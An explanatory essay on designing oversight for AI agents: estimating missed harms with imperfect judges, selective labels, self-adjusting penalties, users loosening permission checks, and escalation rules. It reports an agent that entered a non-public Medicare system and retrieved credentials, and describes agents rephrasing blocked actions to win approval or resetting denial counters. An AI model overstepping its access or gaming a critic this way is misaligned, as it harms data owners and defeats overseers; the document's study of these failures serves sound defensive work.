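Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models that judge whether answers are correct. To estimate the judge's two rates, they compare its verdicts with human labels on a smaller set of cases, called a calibration set.

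Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It will flag about 15 of the 17 wrong approvals, along with 1% of the right ones, or 995. The raw count is therefore about 1,010, which is about sixty times the true number. Correcting for the judge's error rates gives a wrong-approval share of (0.010152 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.89, or 0.017%, which is 17 approvals.

The correction works here only because the example gives the exact specificity. If the overseer assumed a specificity of 99% and the true value were 98.9%, the formula would give about 129 wrong approvals. If the true value were 99.1%, it would give about minus 95. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 right approvals, which is more work than the random audit the judge was supposed to replace.

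Lee and colleagues give a way to calculate this uncertainty. If the calibration set has m₁ wrong approvals and m₀ right ones, and the judge audits n approvals, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − w)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + w² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

When wrong approvals are rare, w² is tiny, so the last term in the square brackets is close to zero. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the specificity, so most of the cases people label should be right approvals. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a few cases of each kind, perhaps ten, and using the judge's apparent error rates to decide how to divide the rest.

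Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) also find in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that the simple correction is unstable when human labels are scarce. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the cases by the judge's confidence. These gains are worthwhile but too small to fix an estimate that can range from minus 95 to 129.

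The judge is more useful for finding wrong approvals than for counting them. A person who reads the 1,010 approvals it flags will find about 15 of the 17 wrong ones, while reading 17,500 random entries would turn up about three. If the judge is run on only the 1,990 hard-to-reverse approvals, it will flag about 33, of which 13 or 14 will be real mistakes. The correction is also far more stable for this smaller group, where the same error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity moves the estimate only from 15 to about 17.

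All of this depends on the judge having a sensitivity of 90% on the harmful actions that the critic approved, and an overseer could easily measure its sensitivity on all harmful actions instead. If the judge shares many of the critic's mistakes, as a second monitor often does, it might flag 90% of all harmful actions but only a quarter of the critic's misses, or about four of the 17. The calibration set should therefore contain actions that the critic wrongly approved, such as seeded actions that it let through and past incidents.

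### A breach that took weeks to discover

A complete record of an agent's actions is useful only once someone examines it. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent got into the non-public part of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there and retrieved aggregate statistics, internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

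The agent used an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so there is no reason to assume that a critic approved its commands. But the delay in discovering the commands would matter just as much if a critic had wrongly approved them.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the Australian government released. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next day, 84 days after the breach.

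OpenAI found the breach because it had begun reviewing old training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. If a company reviews its records at a regular interval T, the average delay between a harmful action and the next review is T ÷ 2. Without a schedule, the delay depends on when another incident prompts a review. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

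Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's own systems didn't detect the intrusion either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have come to light if the company hadn't sent its email.

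Auditing at this scale can be expensive. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, which used its own models to help examine about 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Its early findings about the Medicare breach also needed correcting. The September email to Services Australia reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the list of retrieved material that OpenAI published later that month included them.

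## What happens when a system learns only from the failures it sees?

An overseer will probably adjust an approver in response to the failures she knows about. For example, a builder adds a rule to the critic's instructions after an incident, or the owner of the kitchen robot tells it to be less fussy after it fails to clear the counter for the third time. But if the overseer hears about most of the wrong blocks and few of the wrong approvals, her adjustments will tend to make the approver more lenient than she would want.

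In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, the critic made about 40 wrong blocks and three or four wrong approvals. Suppose users report half of the wrong blocks, and a quarter of the wrong approvals are discovered. The overseer hears about 20 wrong blocks and perhaps one wrong approval, so she makes the critic less strict. This halves the wrong blocks and doubles the wrong approvals. She now hears about 10 wrong blocks and one or two wrong approvals. The number of failures she knows about has fallen by more than 40%, even though the critic now approves twice as many harmful actions.

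### What a block hides

An overseer who receives a complaint about a block learns that the block annoyed someone, but not whether it was wrong. To judge that, she would need to know what the action would have done, which she can't observe because the block stopped the action.

The share of sessions with a block isn't enough to tell whether a critic blocks the right actions. Anthropic reports that at the payroll company Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, and presents this as evidence that the critic is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a critic that blocked actions at random could also produce a block in 10% of sessions, and in the example above, about 40 of the critic's 57 blocks were mistakes.

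Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) defines it as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant would stay out of trouble before trial only if it grants bail.

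Records of past decisions can mislead people who use them to test a new decision-maker. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresent their accuracy for applicants in general. Similarly, if builders test a new critic only on actions the old critic allowed, they will learn little about how it handles the kinds of action the old one blocked.

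The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give some cases more weight. If a bank approved one in ten low-income applicants, it can count each approved applicant as ten, but this is impossible if it approved none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even when the record contains everything relevant.

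A judge may notice something about a defendant that nobody writes down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this case, in which the data may narrow an algorithm's performance only to a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome recorded.

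Differences between decision-makers can fill in some of the missing data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that one judge might release a defendant whom another would detain, so the lenient judge's cases contain information that the strict judge's lack. A company could compare teams that use a strict critic with teams that use a lenient one, although the teams with the lenient critic would suffer any extra harm.

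An overseer of software agents can test a blocked command in a sandbox, as CAPER does, whereas a court can't both detain and release the same person. Sometimes reading the command is enough. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The critic blocked this, and anyone reading the command could tell that the block was right.

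### Tasting apples

A learner that sees outcomes only for the items it accepts has to decide whether to accept some items just to learn more. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) turned this into a mathematical problem in *Apple tasting*. A learner looks at apples one at a time, accepts or rejects each, and finds out whether an apple is good only if it accepts it. Accepting a bad apple and rejecting a good one are both mistakes, but the learner discovers only the first kind.

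A learner is offered 10,000 apples, 100 each of 100 varieties, and at most one variety is good. If it tries one apple of each variety, it could eat 100 bad apples. If it leaves a variety untried, that variety may be the good one, and the learner will reject 100 good apples. Either way, it risks about 100 mistakes, which is the square root of 10,000. If it also learned whether the apples it rejected were good, it could reject everything until it heard about a good one, and would make at most one mistake.

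Now suppose every variety is good except one. The learner can accept everything and learn from the first bad apple which variety to avoid, so it again makes only one mistake. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair of problems. The two are equally hard for a learner that is always told the right answer, but differ greatly in difficulty for one that is told only after accepting.

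Raman and colleagues also restate the original paper's general result. Take a learner that always hears the truth, and let M₊ be the most bad apples it would accept and M₋ the most good apples it would reject. If a fixed rule determines which apples are good, there is a way to convert this learner into one that hears the truth only after accepting, and over N apples its expected number of mistakes is at most

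M₊ + 2√(N × M₋)

With 10,000 apples, and M₊ and M₋ both equal to 4, the limit rises from 8 mistakes to 4 + 2 × 200, or 404. The whole increase comes from mistakes the learner can't see. With a million apples, the limit is 4,004 mistakes, so the limit on the error rate falls from about 4% to 0.4%. The learner improves slowly, provided it keeps accepting some apples it would otherwise reject.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that the learner can choose these apples by a fixed procedure instead of by chance, though the limit on its mistakes is then somewhat higher. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which apple to consider next, which makes some problems much easier. Choosing the order wouldn't help with the 100 varieties, because the learner would still have to try each one or risk rejecting all the good apples.

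*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies the idea to a program that learns from a rule of thumb and from an expert who is expensive to consult. A classifier predicts whether the two would disagree, and if so, the program consults the expert. Wrong predictions of agreement would otherwise go unnoticed, so the program also consults the expert on a random sample of the cases where the classifier predicts agreement. It samples separately for each type of action, because some types are much more common than others, and consults the expert more often when the imbalance is large.

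An overseer could use both refinements in her audits, for example by setting separate quotas for deletions, uploads and permission changes. But when an action might do lasting damage, she shouldn't copy the apple taster by allowing what she would normally block. A sandbox or a harmless decoy can provide much of the same information.

### Eating the apple without tasting it

Apple tasters notice immediately when an apple is bad, an advantage that overseers of agents lack. When the critic lets the robot discard the sourdough starter, the owner loses it without noticing, so she learns nothing from the mistake.

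An overseer has to investigate approvals to learn which were wrong. Grant and Leslie (2021) describe the same problem in credit-card fraud in *Apple Tasting Revisited*. A card company can find out immediately whether a transaction is fraudulent only by investigating it, which costs money. It must investigate enough transactions to learn what fraud looks like, but not so many that it wastes effort on honest customers.

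How fast a learner can learn depends on which choices reveal the truth. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) sorts such problems by regret, which is how much worse a learner does than if it had made the best single choice every time. The table gives the order of growth of regret in the worst case, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

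| How the learner can find out the truth | Class | Regret over N rounds | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of its ordinary choices reveals it, as in apple tasting | Easy | √N | 1,000 |
| Only a separate check reveals it, and every check has a cost | Hard | N^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| No choice reveals it | Hopeless | N | 1,000,000 |

If wrong approvals are silent, neither allowing nor blocking an action reveals whether it was harmful. An overseer who uses audits faces a problem like the one in the middle row. If she has no audits or other source of information about harm, her problem is like the one in the bottom row, where the average loss per action may not fall however long she runs the agent.

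### A penalty that adjusts itself

A designer who tunes an impact penalty by hand lowers λ until the agent does something useful, and may never find out what else it does. In May 2026, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati proposed a system that adjusts λ in response to harm, which they call Calibrated Collective Oversight. As they describe in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, it keeps the form of the original penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from several critics, which can be language models. At each step:

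1. Every critic scores each possible action and a baseline action, such as doing nothing.
2. The system adds up how far the critics' scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline. This sum is the action's penalty.
3. It takes the action with the highest value of the agent's own score minus λ × penalty.
4. It observes how much harm the action did, as a loss between 0 and 1, and updates λ:

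new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

α (alpha) is the average loss the overseer is willing to accept, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel out one harmful step. λ rises and the agent becomes more cautious if more than one step in 20 does harm, and λ falls if fewer do.

The update rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), which tried it in simulations of robot navigation, stock trading and manufacturing. Its guarantee follows from adding up all the changes to λ, which gives

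average loss = α + (current λ − starting λ) ÷ (η × number of steps)

There is a limit to how high λ can go. Call it λ\* when it is just high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline. The baseline does no harm, so from there λ can only fall, and it never gets more than η above λ\*. As a result,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ\* − starting λ) ÷ η + 1) ÷ number of steps

If λ starts at 0, λ\* is 1 and η is 0.1, the extra term is 11 divided by the number of steps. That allows 11 percentage points above the target after 100 steps, but only 1.1 after 1,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses, so tomorrow's tasks don't have to resemble today's.

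It depends on three other assumptions. The baseline must be harmless, so it can't be doing nothing when the system is at the wheel of a moving car. The critics must also give every other action a penalty above zero. If they all scored discarding the starter the same as standing still, no value of λ would stop the system from discarding it. The system must also observe every loss exactly, right after the action that caused it.

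A penalty for a harmful action can be too small even if it isn't zero. Suppose the agent scores a harmful action 5 points higher than the baseline. If the critics' scores for the action differ from their baseline scores by 10 in total, a λ of 0.5 is enough to stop it. If they differ by only 1, λ has to reach 5, which would probably stop a lot of harmless work too.

The penalty also increases by the same amount whether a critic rates an action as much kinder than the baseline or much crueller, so the system can suppress unusually good actions. Because the system controls an average, Overman and Bayati don't recommend relying on it to prevent extremely rare catastrophes.

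### Results in two games

Overman and Bayati tested the system on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, usually about five, by how much they would help it in the game. Five critics, all running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

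| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were fairly close to the targets, though slightly too high at 5%, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target did not noticeably reduce the agent's reward, since the gap between 55.5 and 54.0 is well within the variation between runs, but the 5% target cut it by about a quarter. In *Pendragon Rising*, even the 15% target cut the reward by about a fifth.

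However, the table includes only the violations that separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected, and this count determined the baseline, the loss and the reported results. An agent that always takes the baseline will have 0.0% violations by definition. If the counting model missed a subtle deception, λ didn't rise and the deception isn't in the table. The experiment shows that the system can hold detected violations near a target, but it doesn't measure how many go undetected.

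### What silence does to the target

The effect of missed losses is easy to work out. Let d be the probability that the system sees a loss when one occurs, and suppose that it records a harmless step whenever it misses one. The update rule then holds the rate of seen losses at α. Since the seen rate is d times the true rate, in the long run

true rate = α ÷ d

If α is 5% and the system detects a quarter of the losses, the controller works as intended and its log shows a loss rate of 5%, but the true rate is 20%.

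The true rate stops rising when λ reaches zero, because the agent then acts as if there were no penalty. In the table below, the rate without a penalty is 21.5%, as in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, and the target is 5%.

| Chance of seeing a loss (d) | Losses in the log | True losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 21.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 21.5% |

Once d falls below about 23%, λ goes to zero and the penalty has no effect. The log then looks better than it did when the system was working, because it shows fewer losses than the target allows. An overseer who read only the log might conclude that she could safely use a more capable agent.

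This limit requires a rule that λ can't go below zero. Overman and Bayati add that rule in another experiment, but their basic algorithm doesn't include it. If λ becomes negative, the penalty turns into a bonus for departing from the baseline, and the agent could do more harm than it would with no penalty.

If the overseer knew d, she could correct for it by lowering the target. To keep true losses at 5% when the system detects a quarter of them, she would set α to 1.25%. Audits and seeded tests can help her estimate d, and an audit that reports its findings to the controller also raises d. But if she sets the target for a d of 25% and d later drops to 12.5%, the true rate will double to 10% without any change in the log.

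A single value of d also assumes that the system is equally likely to detect every kind of loss. In the kitchen, the owner always sees a broken plate but may never learn what happened to the starter. Suppose a λ of 0.2 stops the robot from handling plates recklessly. The critics rate discarding the jar as only slightly harmful, so protecting it takes a λ of 1. The controller responds only to broken plates, so λ will settle around 0.2. The robot will break plates at the target rate and throw out every jar of starter it finds.

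### Why noise and delay do less damage

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends its guarantee to imperfect observations, including those with random noise that averages out to zero. A judge with this kind of noise sometimes reports too much harm and sometimes too little, but the errors largely cancel out, so their effect on the average shrinks as the number of steps grows.

Missed losses don't cancel out in this way, because they always make the record look better. In the example with true losses of 20% and seen losses of 5%, the estimate is too low by 15 percentage points on average, however long the system runs.

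Another extension drops the requirement that errors average out and assumes only that no single observation is wrong by more than a fixed amount. The guarantee then gets worse by up to that amount, permanently. When the system misses a total loss, it records 0 instead of 1, so the fixed amount has to be 1. With a target of 5%, the guarantee would limit average losses to 105%, which any system satisfies because losses can't exceed 100%.

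Delay in discovering losses does little lasting damage if it is limited. If every loss comes to light within 200 steps, the guarantee loosens by 20 percentage points after 1,000 steps, but only by 2 after 10,000. This covers the owner who misses her starter at the weekend, but not harm that nobody ever discovers. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many realistic settings, reliable information about losses is sparse, or the losses are assessed by a judge that can be wrong.

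### Users who loosened the checks themselves

People also adjust safeguards in response to the failures they see, and they see needless interruptions more often than harm. Every unnecessary permission request gives a Claude Code user a reason to loosen its checks, but she has a reason to tighten them only if she finds out that a command did damage.

Anthropic's data on users' settings from June 2026 fit this account. About 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent, such as one that allows every Python program. These two groups made up nearly all of the 49.5% who had written any rule, and the share with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions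 started in bypass mode.

Visible over-caution can lead to silent approvals. For example, a month after a developer allows all Python programs, the agent writes a Python script that deletes files she needs, and no approval request appears. Overman and Bayati's controller would at least raise λ after an observed loss, but a rule in a settings file stays until somebody removes it. Even auto mode only suspends such broad rules until the user switches to another mode.

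A more favourable reading is that users were sensibly getting rid of useless friction. Anthropic says that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also don't approve everything without thinking, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. And the requests may have offered little protection. If users are no better than the paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would have to answer thousands of requests to stop about three of the 20 harmful actions in the earlier example. A busy developer could reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the effort.

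Some of the figures also sound worse than they are. The 62% combines people who switched off every check with people who once clicked "don't ask again", which is a much smaller step. Some sessions in bypass mode may have run in isolated environments where the agent could do little damage.

This reading is probably right about most of the requests, but it doesn't justify such broad rules where narrow ones would have removed the same annoyance. Users also couldn't easily judge what they were giving up. A developer can count the requests that wasted her time, but if a broad rule lets a harmful command through and she doesn't notice the damage, the rule will seem harmless to her.

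Gusto's experience is some evidence that annoyance leads people to drop useful checks too. According to Anthropic, the company adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. That is one customer's story in a product announcement. Settings data can't show how often people drop useful checks, because removing a useful check and removing a useless one produce the same rule. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to compare how much harm occurs in similar sessions with broad rules, narrow rules and no rules, and it has not published such a comparison.

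## How should fallback and escalation be designed?

People loosen a check that keeps interrupting them, so designers have good reason to make each block less disruptive. The disruption depends partly on the fallback, which is what the system does after a block or when it has no trusted verdict. It also depends on escalation, which passes a decision to a more reliable or more accountable judge, often a person.

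### Blocking without stopping

When the critic in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". The company says a wrong block then requires only a single retry, because the agent usually finds another way. If the critic blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user.

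OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, uses a similar design. It works in a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. A reviewing model allowed 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. The agent found a safer path after four of the blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people answered three questions instead of 720. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

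Both systems count denials, so a wrong approval never brings in a person. In Codex, it can also prevent escalation, because any verdict other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. Suppose the kitchen robot proposes to empty the unlabelled jar and then to compost its contents, and the critic blocks both. The robot then proposes to "discard spoiled food", and the critic allows it. This approval resets the count to zero, and the robot throws away the sourdough starter in the jar.

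Retries also give an agent more chances to get a harmful action approved. If the critic misses 17% of harmful actions and judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. If it always gives all three the same verdict, the chance stays at 17%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, which is a good reason to limit the number of attempts.

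Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation for Claude Code, explains that repeated blocks usually mean the critic lacks context about the user's infrastructure. The counter that tracks these blocks therefore mostly detects over-caution, which an attentive user would probably have noticed anyway.

### How likely must harm be before a block is worthwhile?

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, B the cost of a wrong block and H the cost of a wrong approval. If correct verdicts cost nothing, allowing the action costs pH on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

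p > B ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a wrong approval is 200 times as bad as a retry, so H is 200. If a wrong block only forces one retry, B is 1 and the threshold for blocking is 1 ÷ 201, or 0.5%. If a block ends the session and loses a morning's work, B might be 50, and the threshold is 50 ÷ 250, or 20%. Making blocks easy to recover from therefore lets the overseer stop actions that are forty times less likely to be harmful, even though the critic's judgement hasn't improved.

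Real losses fall between these two. If a retry counts as a loss of 1 and a question to the user as a loss of 10, the seven blocks in OpenAI's snapshot average about 4.9, which would put the threshold at 2.4%. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so 4.9 is only a guess at the loss from a wrong one. A question asked at midnight may also wait until morning, which raises B. B also includes losses that nobody reports, such as a poor substitute or a dropped step.

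### Silence lowers the threshold

A wrong approval often does more damage the longer it goes undiscovered. Suppose one does 50 units of damage at once and 5 more each day. The table shows how the blocking threshold changes.

| Time until discovery | H | Threshold if a block costs a retry (B = 1) | Threshold if a block ends the session (B = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 30 days | 200 | 0.5% | 20% |
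| 84 days | 470 | 0.2% | 9.6% |

The daily damage figure is invented, but Services Australia did take 84 days to learn of the Medicare breach. Real harm often grows in jumps, as when the owner's bin is emptied. Either way, two actions that do the same damage at first should have different thresholds if people would notice only one of them. An approver should need less suspicion to stop a change that quietly corrupts old records than to stop one that takes down a busy website.

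Audits raise the threshold again. If a weekly audit found every wrong approval, the average delay would be 3.5 days, H would be 67.5, and the threshold when retries take little effort would be about 1.5%. An overseer who audits often can use a more lenient approver, unless the audits miss most wrong approvals.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a person always decides correctly. Let E be the loss from asking her, H the loss from a wrong approval, B the loss from a wrong block, and p the chance that the action is harmful. Asking has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above E ÷ H, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below 1 − E ÷ B. If E is 10, H is 200 and B is 50, the system should ask whenever p is between 5% and 80%. If a wrong block leads to only one retry, the system should never ask, because the loss from asking is greater than the loss from the retry.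 This supports letting the agent retry first and calling a person when retries fail.

But people don't always decide correctly. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer misses that share of harmful actions, the expected loss from asking is 10 + 0.864 × 200p, plus the loss from any harmless actions the reviewer refuses. When p is 20%, this is about 45 even without those refusals, compared with 40 for either allowing or blocking. With this reviewer, asking never has the lowest expected loss, whatever the value of p. With a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions, asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 6% and 57%.

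Escalation is worthwhile only if the person reads the request. Each extra question makes that a little less likely, so designers shouldn't treat asking a human as a precaution with no downside.

### Can a model tell when it should ask?

The approver's own doubt is an obvious trigger for escalation. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight language models use doubt when deciding whether to escalate. Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. In the main test, each model also received the accuracy of a simple statistical model on similar cases.

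From these choices, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act or ask, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two models would have asked more than half the time even at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its architecture predicted this threshold. Without the accuracy figure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons.

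Instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, and let it reason for longer, it chose the lower-cost option 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. They also trained a small Qwen model to write out the expected cost before choosing, and it then made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision it hadn't seen in training. When they removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Models can evidently learn to calculate when to escalate, but they still need a reliable probability for the calculation.

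DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in a model's estimates shifts its effective threshold by the same amount. This is a serious problem for an approver with a low threshold. If it underestimates every chance of harm by one percentage point, a threshold of 0.5% effectively becomes 1.5%, and it approves actions with up to three times the intended risk.

### Confidence with a guarantee

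Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human labels to decide when to trust a model's confidence. Their models judged which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if its confidence is below a threshold. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. For a single judge, the threshold comes from four steps:

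1. Collect cases that people have already judged. The main test used 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for the small number of cases.
4. Keep lowering the threshold while this limit stays within the target, and use the last value that passes.

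With the settings in the main test, the method has at least a 90% chance of choosing a threshold at which the system will agree with people on at least 90% of the new cases it judges, provided that those cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. A designer who tunes an impact penalty also lowers a number until the system becomes useful, but here the designer can use the labels to check the errors at every step and so knows when to stop.

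On a set of text summaries, the system judged 55.7% of cases and met the 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it reported at least 90% confidence covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of runs, because GPT-4 was overconfident. Jung and colleagues got better confidence estimates by having the model imitate five annotators from examples of their choices and treating disagreement among the imitations as low confidence. On a set of real chatbot conversations, the system reached over 80% agreement while judging 79.1% of cases.

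An overseer couldn't use the same target for approvals. If 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a critic that allows everything is right 99.8% of the time, so it would easily meet a 90% target. She would have to limit either the share of approvals that are wrong or the miss rate. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than one approval in 1,000 is wrong, she would need about 2,300 labelled approvals with no mistakes among them. To measure the miss rate, she would need labelled harmful actions, which seeded tests can supply.

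The agent can instead monitor its own chance of success. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studies an agent that can hand over to a stronger model while still reasoning. Shaikh proves that, under certain independence assumptions, the best policy is to hand over when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold that changes over time. This estimate also has to be learned from labelled examples.

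Confidence triggers catch wrong approvals that the approver is unsure about, and they require more human attention the more often it is unsure. They don't help when the approver is confident but wrong, for example when it accepts the robot's description of the starter as spoiled food.

### Triggers based on the action

A designer can have certain kinds of action escalated every time, whether or not the critic has doubts. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask" rule that always triggers a permission request for commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI requires approval before its agents contact unfamiliar internet domains.

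Some users choose similar categories. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure.

These triggers catch serious wrong approvals even when the agent has a persuasive reason, because escalation doesn't depend on the reason. Broader categories send more questions to people. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, 10,000 actions would produce about 1,000 questions, far more than the three in OpenAI's snapshot, and people would probably soon stop reading them.

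A trigger can also fail silently. Anthropic warns that the rule for "git push" doesn't match a command with an option between the two words. The user would see no approval request and might assume that the agent hadn't pushed anything.

For a few categories of action, a designer may prefer to rule out automatic approval. Auto mode treats data exfiltration (sending private code or secrets somewhere external) this way. Even a user's explicit request doesn't clear it, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This prevents the critic from misreading consent, and it takes up her attention only when she wants the action. But the critic still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category. A fixed "deny" rule takes effect before the critic sees the action, though it catches only the wording that its author anticipated.

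The user can also remove such protection by accident. If she writes her own list of forbidden categories and leaves out the marker that keeps the defaults, Anthropic's built-in rule on exfiltration no longer applies. The agent would keep working, perhaps with fewer blocks. Claude Code can print the rules in force, and she should check them after every change.

Limits that she states in conversation can also be lost. If she writes "don't push", the critic will block pushes, but it knows about the limit only from rereading the conversation each time. When a long conversation is shortened to fit the model's memory, her message can be removed, and the critic will no longer see the limit.

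### Disagreement, chance and plans

A second monitor can trigger human review without having the power to block actions. In the earlier example of two critics with correlated errors, the second would object to about 13 actions that the first had allowed, only one of them harmful. If the system sent all 13 to a person, she would have a reasonable chance of reading them properly, and the 12 harmless actions would be delayed rather than blocked. Escalating disagreements catches mistakes that only one monitor makes, but it misses the two or three harmful actions that both allow.

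Randomly selecting actions for human review can catch wrong approvals that monitors miss, because the selection doesn't depend on any monitor's output. But a person who reviews one action in 100 before it runs will see only about 1% of the wrong approvals, so this is a poor way to prevent harm. It is better for estimating how much harm gets through, though that takes large samples. The overseer can also hide seeded tests among the selected actions.

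Reviewing a whole plan takes one careful reading per task. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, but normally can't edit the project's files until the user approves the plan, which she can rewrite first. This lets her catch a misunderstood aim before it does any harm, and users reject plans far more often than individual commands. But a plan doesn't show what every command will do, and when she accepts one, she can choose to let auto mode handle the rest.

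Whatever triggered the escalation, the user's answer should authorise as little as possible. If a Codex user overrides a denial, her approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks it and can refuse again. In auto mode, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Narrow approvals take a few more words, but they make it harder for a critic to treat one approval as permission for the next action.

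### When doing nothing is dangerous

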